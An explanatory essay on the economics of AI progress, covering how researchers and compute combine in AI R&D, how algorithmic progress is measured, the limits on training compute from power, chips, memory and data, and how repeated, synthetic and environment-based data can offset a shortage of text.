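Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai. They took research compute spending from the companies' listing documents and estimated the cost of final runs from the number of operations used to train each released model, chip speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the rental price. Final runs came to 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's result fits the idea that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others, but Z.ai's does not. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share of spending on final runs would be about 12%.

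These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations performed than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait between runs or fix failed jobs.

A sensible lab moves chips between uses until an extra chip is worth about the same in each. At that point compute limits experiments and final runs equally, whatever share each gets, so the split does not show that experiments are more constrained. The 2024 figures are also old. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its reported 2024 spending. Running AI systems as researchers was a negligible use of compute in 2024 and may not be now.

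### Growth accounting

The economist Robert Solow measured technological progress as the part of economic growth that more capital and labour could not explain. Forecasters measure algorithmic progress in AI the same way. If capability, measured in effective compute, is $C = A \cdot T$, where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, then $A = C/T$. Forecasters therefore count anything that raises capability without raising $T$ as better algorithms, including better data and training aimed at particular benchmarks. Errors in $T$ also cause errors in $A$, and developers have published little about their training compute since 2024.

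Forecasters can estimate $A$ by picking a level of capability and measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. This method often relies on a handful of models and has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. They can also fit one equation to many models. One such estimate assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting that assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower, according to the Epoch AI essay, whose writer co-wrote the estimate. The essay's best guess for total progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

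A bigger difficulty for finding bottlenecks is the multiplication itself. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose good algorithms are plentiful, so $A$ exceeds $T$ and capability equals $T^2$. If compute then grows fourfold, capability grows 16-fold, which is four doublings. All four would stop without more compute, but growth accounting attributes a factor of 4 to algorithms, so a forecaster would wrongly conclude that half the doublings would continue.

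Many forecasters then compare algorithmic progress with the research effort behind it, but effort is hard to measure too. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from image recognition, and counting a company's staff misses the academics whose work it uses. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey the available methods in *Estimating Idea Production* and warn that such difficulties can make the estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

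### Input ratios and relative prices

Spending shares give elasticities for one mix of inputs. To find out how easily a lab could change the mix, economists look at what it does when prices change. For a cost-minimising lab with a CES production function,

$$\log\frac{E}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\,\log\frac{w}{r}$$

where $E$ is experimental compute, $L$ is the number of researchers, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. A regression of the input ratio on the price ratio therefore has a slope of $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution.

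Whitfill and Wu ran regressions of this kind for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024, and the results were inconclusive. The method assumes that only relative prices changed the labs' preferred mix of compute and researchers. But during those years researchers also discovered how much larger models could do, which gave labs a reason to buy more compute even if prices stayed the same. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute, and compute per researcher rises fourfold. The regression gives $\sigma = 2$. If the discovery alone would have doubled compute per researcher, the true value is 1.

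Rationing biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Labs that can't get chips won't shift towards compute even when the listed price is low, so the inputs look harder to substitute than they are. Adding more labs to the data would help less than expected, because they all face similar chip prices in any given year. Most of the price variation is between years, and much else changed over that time too.

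### Retraining old models

Researchers can also measure an innovation directly by training a model with and without it and comparing the compute each version needs to reach the same performance. This avoids guessing at what developers did and shows whether the gain depends on the size of the run. The comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM came from such a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that work better at larger scale.

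Such experiments are too expensive to run at large scale. According to the Epoch AI essay, the runs used between $10^{13}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the conclusions about recent models, at around $10^{23}$ FLOP, depend on extrapolating the trends by five orders of magnitude. The study also left out gains from better data and from later stages of training.

Interactions between innovations can distort estimates of their total gain even at a single scale. Suppose each of two innovations halves the required compute when used alone, but together they cut it to an eighth. Removing either one from the modern model, which uses both, raises the requirement fourfold. Multiplying the two results gives a total gain of 16-fold, but the actual gain was 8-fold.

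Retraining models shows forecasters which ideas mattered, but not what it took to find them. An idea that saves compute only in large runs may have taken large runs to discover, or a researcher may have worked it out on paper. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at scale are the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds for future ideas, experimental compute limits progress more than the small amount used in any single test suggests.

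### Asking research managers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper approach of asking managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.

The survey is useful because the answer about both inputs can be compared with the answers about each one alone. The inputs are complements if the gain from increasing both is larger than the separate gains compounded, and substitutes if it is smaller. For example, with two equally weighted inputs and $\sigma = 0.5$, doubling either one alone raises output by 33%. Those two gains compound to 78%, less than the 100% from doubling both. With $\sigma = 2$, doubling either one alone raises output by 46%, and the two gains compound to 112%. This comparison works even if research has diminishing returns to scale.

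Such a survey asks managers to distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% one in circumstances most of them have never seen, and people are not good at this. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Managers may also answer for their own team, which can double its compute by taking chips from another team, although the whole company cannot do this. A good survey would also have to specify how long teams have to adjust, because a team that gets twice the chips tomorrow will use them less well than one that has a year to plan.

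### Randomising staff and compute

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve AI software. Companies normally give the most compute to their best teams, so without randomisation it would be hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent. Ho and Whitfill also proposed experiments on whether algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones, and on how much software progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues extend the idea to randomising labour as well as compute. Using AI systems instead of human researchers could cut the cost, but the results would then describe AI labour, which may combine with compute differently.

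An experiment needs far fewer teams when their budgets differ more. Suppose a company assigns teams to four groups (normal budgets, extra staff, extra compute, and both), and results between similar teams typically differ by a factor of about 1.6. Even by the loose standard that the effect should be twice its standard error, telling $\sigma = 0.5$ from $\sigma = 1$ would take roughly 1,150 teams if "extra" means double, but about 16 if it means ten times as much. Hardly any company could multiply the staff of several teams by ten, but a company could easily do so if the staff were AI systems.

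Even a well-run experiment could miss part of the answer. Teams learn from one another, so a discovery by a well-funded team may improve a poorly funded team's results and make compute look less valuable than it is. Most trials would also last weeks or months and use small models, while testing ideas at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from a randomised allocation of labour and compute. The closest test they describe is one by METR, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up. This suggests that spending on agents was not the binding constraint in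 this task, but the test did not assign budgets at random, and it combined the costs of running the agents and their experiments.

### The missing data

Most of these methods could improve greatly if companies published figures they probably already have. The table lists the main requests from Cunningham and colleagues and what is public so far.

| Data requested | What is public | Use |
|---|---|---|
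| Training compute of models since 2024 | Uncertain outside estimates | Growth accounting |
| R&D spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers | Partial accounts for a few companies | Elasticities from spending shares |
| Staff by role and seniority | Mostly total headcount | Growth of research labour |
| A price index for research inputs | Nothing suitable | Converting spending into research effort |
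| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Small retraining experiments | Finding gains that depend on compute |
| AI's share of technical advances | Staff surveys and counts of code | The contribution of AI labour |

The price index matters because chips get cheaper for the same performance while wages rise. If a lab's spending doubles, its research effort could have more than doubled or grown only modestly, depending on whether it bought mostly chips or labor.

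OpenAI and Anthropic have released some figures, mostly about AI's role in research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to nearly 100%. Forecasters would need the share itself, not just its growth, to calculate an elasticity. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. These figures show that AI does more of the work, but not whether a shortage of labour or of chips was limiting progress.

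Companies have commercial reasons to keep their budgets secret. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. It also recommends that companies track how they divide compute, how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital rather than labour. Forecasters could identify bottlenecks more reliably by combining several of these measures. If capital's share rises while researchers spend more of their week waiting for experiments, compute is probably the tighter limit. If capital's share rises while chips sit idle, the lab has probably bought more compute than its staff and AI systems can use.

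## What could stop computing power from growing, and in what order?

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four possible limits would allow by 2030: power, chip supply, data, and communication delays between chips. The largest runs at the time used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and were growing fourfold a year, which would take them to about $2 \times 10^{29}$ by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that runs of this size would probably be feasible, and that power was likely to become the limit first, followed by chips. By late 2026 the clearest shortage was in chips, specifically the memory that goes into them.

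### The four ceilings

For each limit, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could devote to a single run, and converted the result into FLOP. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
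|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Communication delay | Up to nine months of training | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

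The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and supporting equipment are included, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Against this, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that again, and training runs to last three times as long. The power needed is then

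$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

or about 6 GW, compared with an average of about 20 GW for all US data centres in 2024. The last factor of three isn't a gain in efficiency, because a longer run uses just as much energy but spreads it over more time. If runs stayed as short as Llama's 72 days, the same run would need about 17 GW.

To find out whether a developer could get 6 GW, Epoch AI projected that the capacity of US data centres would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one run. This result is very sensitive to the growth rate, because AI gets only the capacity that other uses leave over. At 12% growth, AI would get 19 GW and the largest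 run about 5 GW, less than the 6 GW needed. At 20%, the largest run could have about 15 GW.

Epoch AI looked at what was holding back AI chip production in 2024. Most AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the processors and then joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, expensive memory that keeps the processor supplied with data. Both the memory and the joining step, called advanced packaging, were scarce. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year and each year's chips to be 44% faster than the last. Its central estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for a run of $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP.

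The data ceiling has the widest range. Epoch AI assumed that developers follow a standard rule, known as Chinchilla, of 20 training tokens per parameter (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and token, so with $D$ tokens the compute is

$$C = 6 \cdot \frac{D}{20} \cdot D = 0.3\,D^2$$

Because the compute estimate depends on the square of the amount of data, a 50-fold uncertainty about data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute. The data estimate covers human-made text, images and video, and leaves out data that AI systems could generate.

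The fourth ceiling exists because a model trains on batches of data one after another. Adding chips doesn't help once communication between them takes most of the time. For example, a model with 700 trillion parameters might have about 900 layers and train on 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. If each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch, training takes about nine months however many chips are used. Such a run would use $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, far above what the other limits are likely to allow.

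### Combining the ceilings

A training run has to fit under all four ceilings, so the lowest one sets the limit. The overall figure of $2 \times 10^{29}$ is near the middle of the range for power across several sites because the other ceilings are mostly higher.

Epoch AI's simulation correlated some of its inputs. For instance, it gave the growth of data-centre power and the growth of chip production a correlation of 0.5, since companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest in power too. Its correlations between the length of training runs and the growth of power and chip production look wrong. Epoch AI argues that developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce, so these two correlations should be negative, but its table gives both as +0.5. Unless the sign is a misprint, the simulated ranges for power and chips are too wide, because longer runs add to the effect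 of fast growth in supply when they should offset slow growth.

The study also did not assess whether anyone would pay for such a run. The chips alone would cost about $200 billion for a three-month run, or about $100 billion for a six-month run.

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, identifies investment as the key uncertainty because it affects all the others. The report projects a largest training run of about $10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030 and finds that none of the technical limits is clearly an obstacle. It expects that run to need about 10 GW, nearly twice the power in the 2024 estimate for half the compute. Run length may explain much of the gap, because the 2024 study assumed runs three times as long, while *AI in 2030* expects them to stay close to their present length.

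One figure in the 2025 report suggests that the trend could slow slightly before 2030: the largest runs were using about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold, as the report projects, the share that one run needs roughly doubles every year. It would reach 26%, the 2024 study's maximum for a single run, after about three and a half years, in 2029. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year instead, the share would reach 26% less than a year later.

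### Installed capacity and new capacity

The two growth rates quoted earlier for the world's AI computing power measure different things. The 3.3-fold annual rate, Epoch AI's average since 2022, is for installed capacity, meaning all the chips in use. The 2.5-fold rate since 2024 is for the new chips that companies add each quarter. That rate is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI found hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

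The two rates are compatible because installed capacity responds slowly to changes in annual additions. If additions had always grown sixfold a year and their growth then dropped to 2.5-fold, installed capacity would still grow 3.1-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third. Epoch AI puts actual growth in the latest year at 2.6-fold. The 3.3-fold average since 2022 therefore includes a boom that has ended, and a forecaster who extends that average will expect too much compute.

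If additions stopped growing, installed capacity in this example would still rise by about 60% in the following year. A supply problem therefore shows up in additions well before it has much effect on the total.

Growth in the computing power of new chips is also a direct test of the 2024 chip forecast. If production grows 30% to 100% a year and chips get 44% faster each year, the computing power of new chips should grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. The observed growth is 2.5-fold a year, well within that range.

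### Memory became the scarcest part

Even at this pace, computing power grew more slowly than buyers wanted. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that chip production began to limit the AI buildout in 2026. Demand had outrun many manufacturers' forecasts, and new factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* said demand still exceeded supply in November.

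Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC increased its packaging capacity from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 a year later, faster than the 60% a year it had planned. Memory became the main bottleneck during 2025.

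Epoch AI estimates that in that year four companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. When processors are short, AI companies can therefore outbid makers of phones and PCs for production. But they already buy nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so more has to come from new production lines or from lines that now make ordinary memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how AI's demand for memory is causing shortages in other industries.

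Memory's share of spending on AI chip components has also grown, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. This is partly because memory is scarce and partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has twice as much as the H200.

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end have moved later. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected it to continue through 2027. Chen's *Samsung* (2026) reported in July that Samsung, one of the three main suppliers, expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028. By October, SK Hynix, the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory in 2024, expected demand to exceed supply through 2030 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026).

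The suppliers know their own expansion plans better than anyone, but they also profit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts. SK Hynix had just reported record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Howell raises the opposite risk, that suppliers will respond to the shortage by building too much. The forecast for 2027 is more reliable than the one for 2030, because factories not yet under construction can't produce much memory by next year.

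### Power and construction

Power has been less of an obstacle for the largest projects than the 2024 study suggested. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks construction with satellite images and permits, and finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI also reports that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the growth in new chips.

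Power could still be scarce, because companies build where they can get electricity, and a project that never gets a connection won't appear in a list of the largest data centres. The grid is also slow to expand. In 2024, new US power plants were waiting five years on average to connect, transformers could take two years to arrive, and new transmission lines took about ten years. Developers can avoid some of these waits by generating their own power from gas, or from solar panels and batteries.

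So far, the main limit on chip production has been packaging, then memory. Advanced processors will probably be next, as AI chips move to a newer manufacturing process that phone makers also use. The 2024 study correctly identified packaging and memory as the near-term limits on chips. It forecast that the supply of processor wafers would not matter much by 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

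The study's ranking of power ahead of chips has not held up so far, but it was for 2030. Epoch AI also pointed out at the time that power might be easier to expand, because the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States has added large amounts of generating capacity before, including a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

### Longer lead times

Growth can slow even if no input runs short, because larger projects take longer. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time, because the larger scale requires a slower kind of construction.

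| What the expansion requires | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
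| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

OpenAI had somewhat over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

The delay is as long as five years because Epoch AI assumes that investors will expand in stages, and the delays at each stage add up. It expects investors to wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next, since the returns are uncertain and the sums are enormous. A rough calculation gives about the same answer. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, which at 2.2-fold growth means about 5.3 rounds of investment for OpenAI. Each round would once have taken a year. Every round adds about four months to the lead time of the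 next, so the average round takes 0.9 years longer than before, and the total delay is just under five years. If OpenAI committed to all the rounds in advance, it would face the longer lead time only once and lose about 1.8 years.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether investors wait. Epoch AI acknowledges that better benchmarks could let investors judge a model's value before it reaches customers, and that companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. Construction can also go much faster than usual, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI thinks these factors will reduce the slowdown but not prevent it. It accepts that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, which would cut the delay to about 1.6 years by the same rough calculation.

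Events since then have gone against the argument as it applies to data centres, but have supported it for chip production. The largest sites take less time to build than the table suggests. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, so neither lab shows the predicted slowdown yet. But the memory shortage fits the argument well. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are investing more and still expect the shortage to persist, because manufacturing has become more complex and new capacity comes slowly.

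Buyers have also stopped waiting to see whether one expansion pays off before committing to the next. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its memory capacity into binding multi-year contracts, and SK Hynix has done the same with more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. These commitments let suppliers start building before those results are known, but they shift the risk to buyers, who will have to pay for memory they don't need if AI revenue disappoints.

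### Money as the common limit

All these expansions need capital, and spending is becoming hard to increase. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Computing power per dollar has improved by about 30% a year, so to keep additions of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would have to increase spending about 1.9-fold a year. Annual spending would then pass $7 trillion in three years, compared with the roughly $60 trillion a year that all the world's workers earn together. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

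The cost of adding computing power could slow its growth even if memory and electricity became plentiful. But AI that could do a large part of the world's work would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so investors who expected it soon might still pay. A fall in investment would affect several inputs at once, so a forecaster who treats chips, electricity and construction as independent risks will underestimate the chance that they all fall short in the same year.

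Spending more relieves some shortages better than others. In 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the 2024 study estimated that building and running a gas plant to power it for one training run would cost at most about $6,000. Epoch AI expected power to rise to 40% of the cost of the chips by 2030. Even then, a company would usually do better to pay twice the normal price for power than to leave its chips idle. High prices therefore won't stop most AI developers from getting power, but a five-year wait for a grid connection might. Paying more helps even less when a company needs memory this year, because buyers are mostly bidding against each other for the same supply until new production lines open.

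### One shortage can postpone another

A memory shortage reduces the number of finished chips, which reduces demand for power. Suppose a region has 1.5 times as much power as its data centres need, and demand grows 1.8-fold a year while supply grows 1.4-fold. The surplus will last about 1.6 years. If a memory shortage slows the growth in demand to 1.5-fold a year, the surplus will last almost six years. During that time power will look like a solved problem, even though its supply is growing no faster than before.

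A power shortage postponed by scarce memory can arrive quickly once new memory factories open, because chip deliveries may jump within a few months while new power plants and transmission lines take years. If utilities cut back their plans while memory was scarce, the power shortage will be worse than if memory had never been scarce. If they kept building, the region will have power ready for the extra chips, and the memory shortage will have delayed the growth of compute without lowering the level it eventually reaches.

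## Can more compute or better methods make up for scarce data?

More compute and better methods can make up for part of a data shortage. Developers have trained on the same text repeatedly, used models to rewrite it and built artificial tasks for models to practise on. AI kept improving after the date by which one forecast had expected good English text to run out. But most of the measured gains are one-off multiples of two to five, while demand for data has been growing 2.4-fold a year, so each method delays the shortage for a limited time.

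### What a larger model can't fix

Researchers judge how well a language model has learned by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

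Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the lowest loss any model can reach, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are penalties for too small a model and too little data.

The best-known model from this work, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original constants, the formula gives it a loss of $1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$. Better training could remove at most the last two terms, a total of about 0.25. With the data fixed, even an infinitely large model would remove only 0.083, about a third of that total.

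These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the data exponent had made the published formula even worse.

| | Original constants | Revised constants |
|---|---|---|
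| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size term | $406.4/N^{0.34}$ | $482.0/N^{0.3478}$ |
| Data term | $410.7/D^{0.28}$ | $2{,}085/D^{0.3658}$ |
| Model-size penalty for Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty for Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Share of the two penalties that an infinite model removes | 34% | 52% |
| Data needed to halve the data penalty | 12 times as much | 6.7 times as much |

The revision makes a data shortage look less severe, although half of the reducible loss still depends on data. The practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter still stands, since the revised constants imply that ratio, whereas the original ones implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the advice.

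The formula assumes that a model trains on each token only once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) points out that the formula therefore can't distinguish the total number of tokens a model trains on from the number of different tokens, and can't represent overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Both limitations matter once developers reuse data.

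### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. If a model goes through $U$ unique tokens once and then repeats them $R$ times, they estimate that the training is worth

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens, with $R^*$ about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original data and 16 passes about 10 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. In one test, a model that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once.

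In this formula, repetition never does harm, though in practice it can. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs that overfitted when estimating the formula. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) instead add a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to $R \cdot N/U$, so repetition does more damage when the model is large relative to the dataset.

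For 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, the best training run under the 2023 formula is a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while under Lovelace and colleagues' full version it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both, the larger model had a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one.

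All of these runs were tiny by the standards of leading labs, so they may understate what repetition can do at full scale. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title for linear regression, a far simpler kind of model, but nobody knows whether the result carries over to language models trained on trillions of tokens.

### Spending compute instead of data

Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary training, making the model larger soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this change, performance kept improving as models got larger, and the best model did as well as ordinary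 training would have done with 2.1 times the data.

They gained more from averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, known as an ensemble. Using five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had the same effect as having 3.75 times the data. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raised this to 5.2 times. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained partly on the output of eight others kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

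By a rough calculation, the five-model ensemble used about 10,000 times the compute that the Chinchilla rule would assign to 200 million tokens. A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year would need more than six years without new data to reach that ratio, so a lab that has only just run short of data could not get the full gain.

Kim and colleagues got a more striking result with specialised data. They trained an existing model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for standard training on 73 billion tokens. But part of the gain came from better training settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token run didn't have that benefit.

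Later work suggests that methods can still improve. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) cut perplexity by 14% compared with earlier recipes when training on 100 million tokens. They did this by adjusting hyperparameters to the size of each run and using ensembles (*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*).

### Synthetic text

Developers can also use a model to write more training text, usually by rewriting existing documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model produce 32 new versions of each document in a 200-million-token dataset. Training on the originals and the new versions was as effective as having 1.48 times as much data. The gain rose to 1.8 times when they lengthened each document with generated explanations of how one part leads to the next. These gains came on top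 of those from ensembles.

The model that did the rewriting was much larger than the models being trained and had learned from far more text, so some of the benefit could have come from its extra knowledge. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the rewriter on the same 5 billion tokens as the final model. The only outside help was brief training on 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. Mixing in the rewrites still beat the best training on the original text alone, at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold.

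A rewriter of this kind can present the same facts in many forms, which makes them harder to memorise word for word and easier to learn from, but it can't add facts that its own training text lacks. Reading a document and writing a new version takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training on the result, so a rewriter as large as the final model adds about two thirds to the compute needed to train on rewritten text.

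It is unclear whether paraphrased text keeps helping as models grow. According to Roberts and colleagues, an earlier study projected that it would stop helping beyond 7 billion parameters. Their own 22-billion-parameter model still gained from it, but in that test they used an outside rewriter and had plenty of natural text.

In some fields, developers can make new examples that are as good as real ones. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that altered copies of the training examples worked as well as fresh data for models that predict the forces between atoms. These alterations follow exact physical rules, since a rotated molecule is still the same molecule, but there are few such rules for text.

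### Code, images and video

Other kinds of data can sometimes replace text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks that involve only ordinary language.

Images and video are a larger reserve of data than text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, and that the web's images and video are equivalent to another 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens. If the images and video were as useful as text, the total supply would be 4.2 times as large as the text alone. That is a generous assumption for skills such as programming or mathematics, since most video contains little of either. Uncertainty about the usefulness of images and video accounts for part of the very wide range in Epoch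 AI's data ceiling for 2030.

### Training environments

Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for existing text. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers therefore need tasks and ways to check the results more than they need examples of people doing the work. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) describes training environments that copy websites such as Airbnb and Amazon almost exactly.

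Building these environments takes skilled labour. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, which supplies such experts, had revenue of roughly $2 billion a year by mid-2026, although this includes fees and customers unrelated to leading labs.

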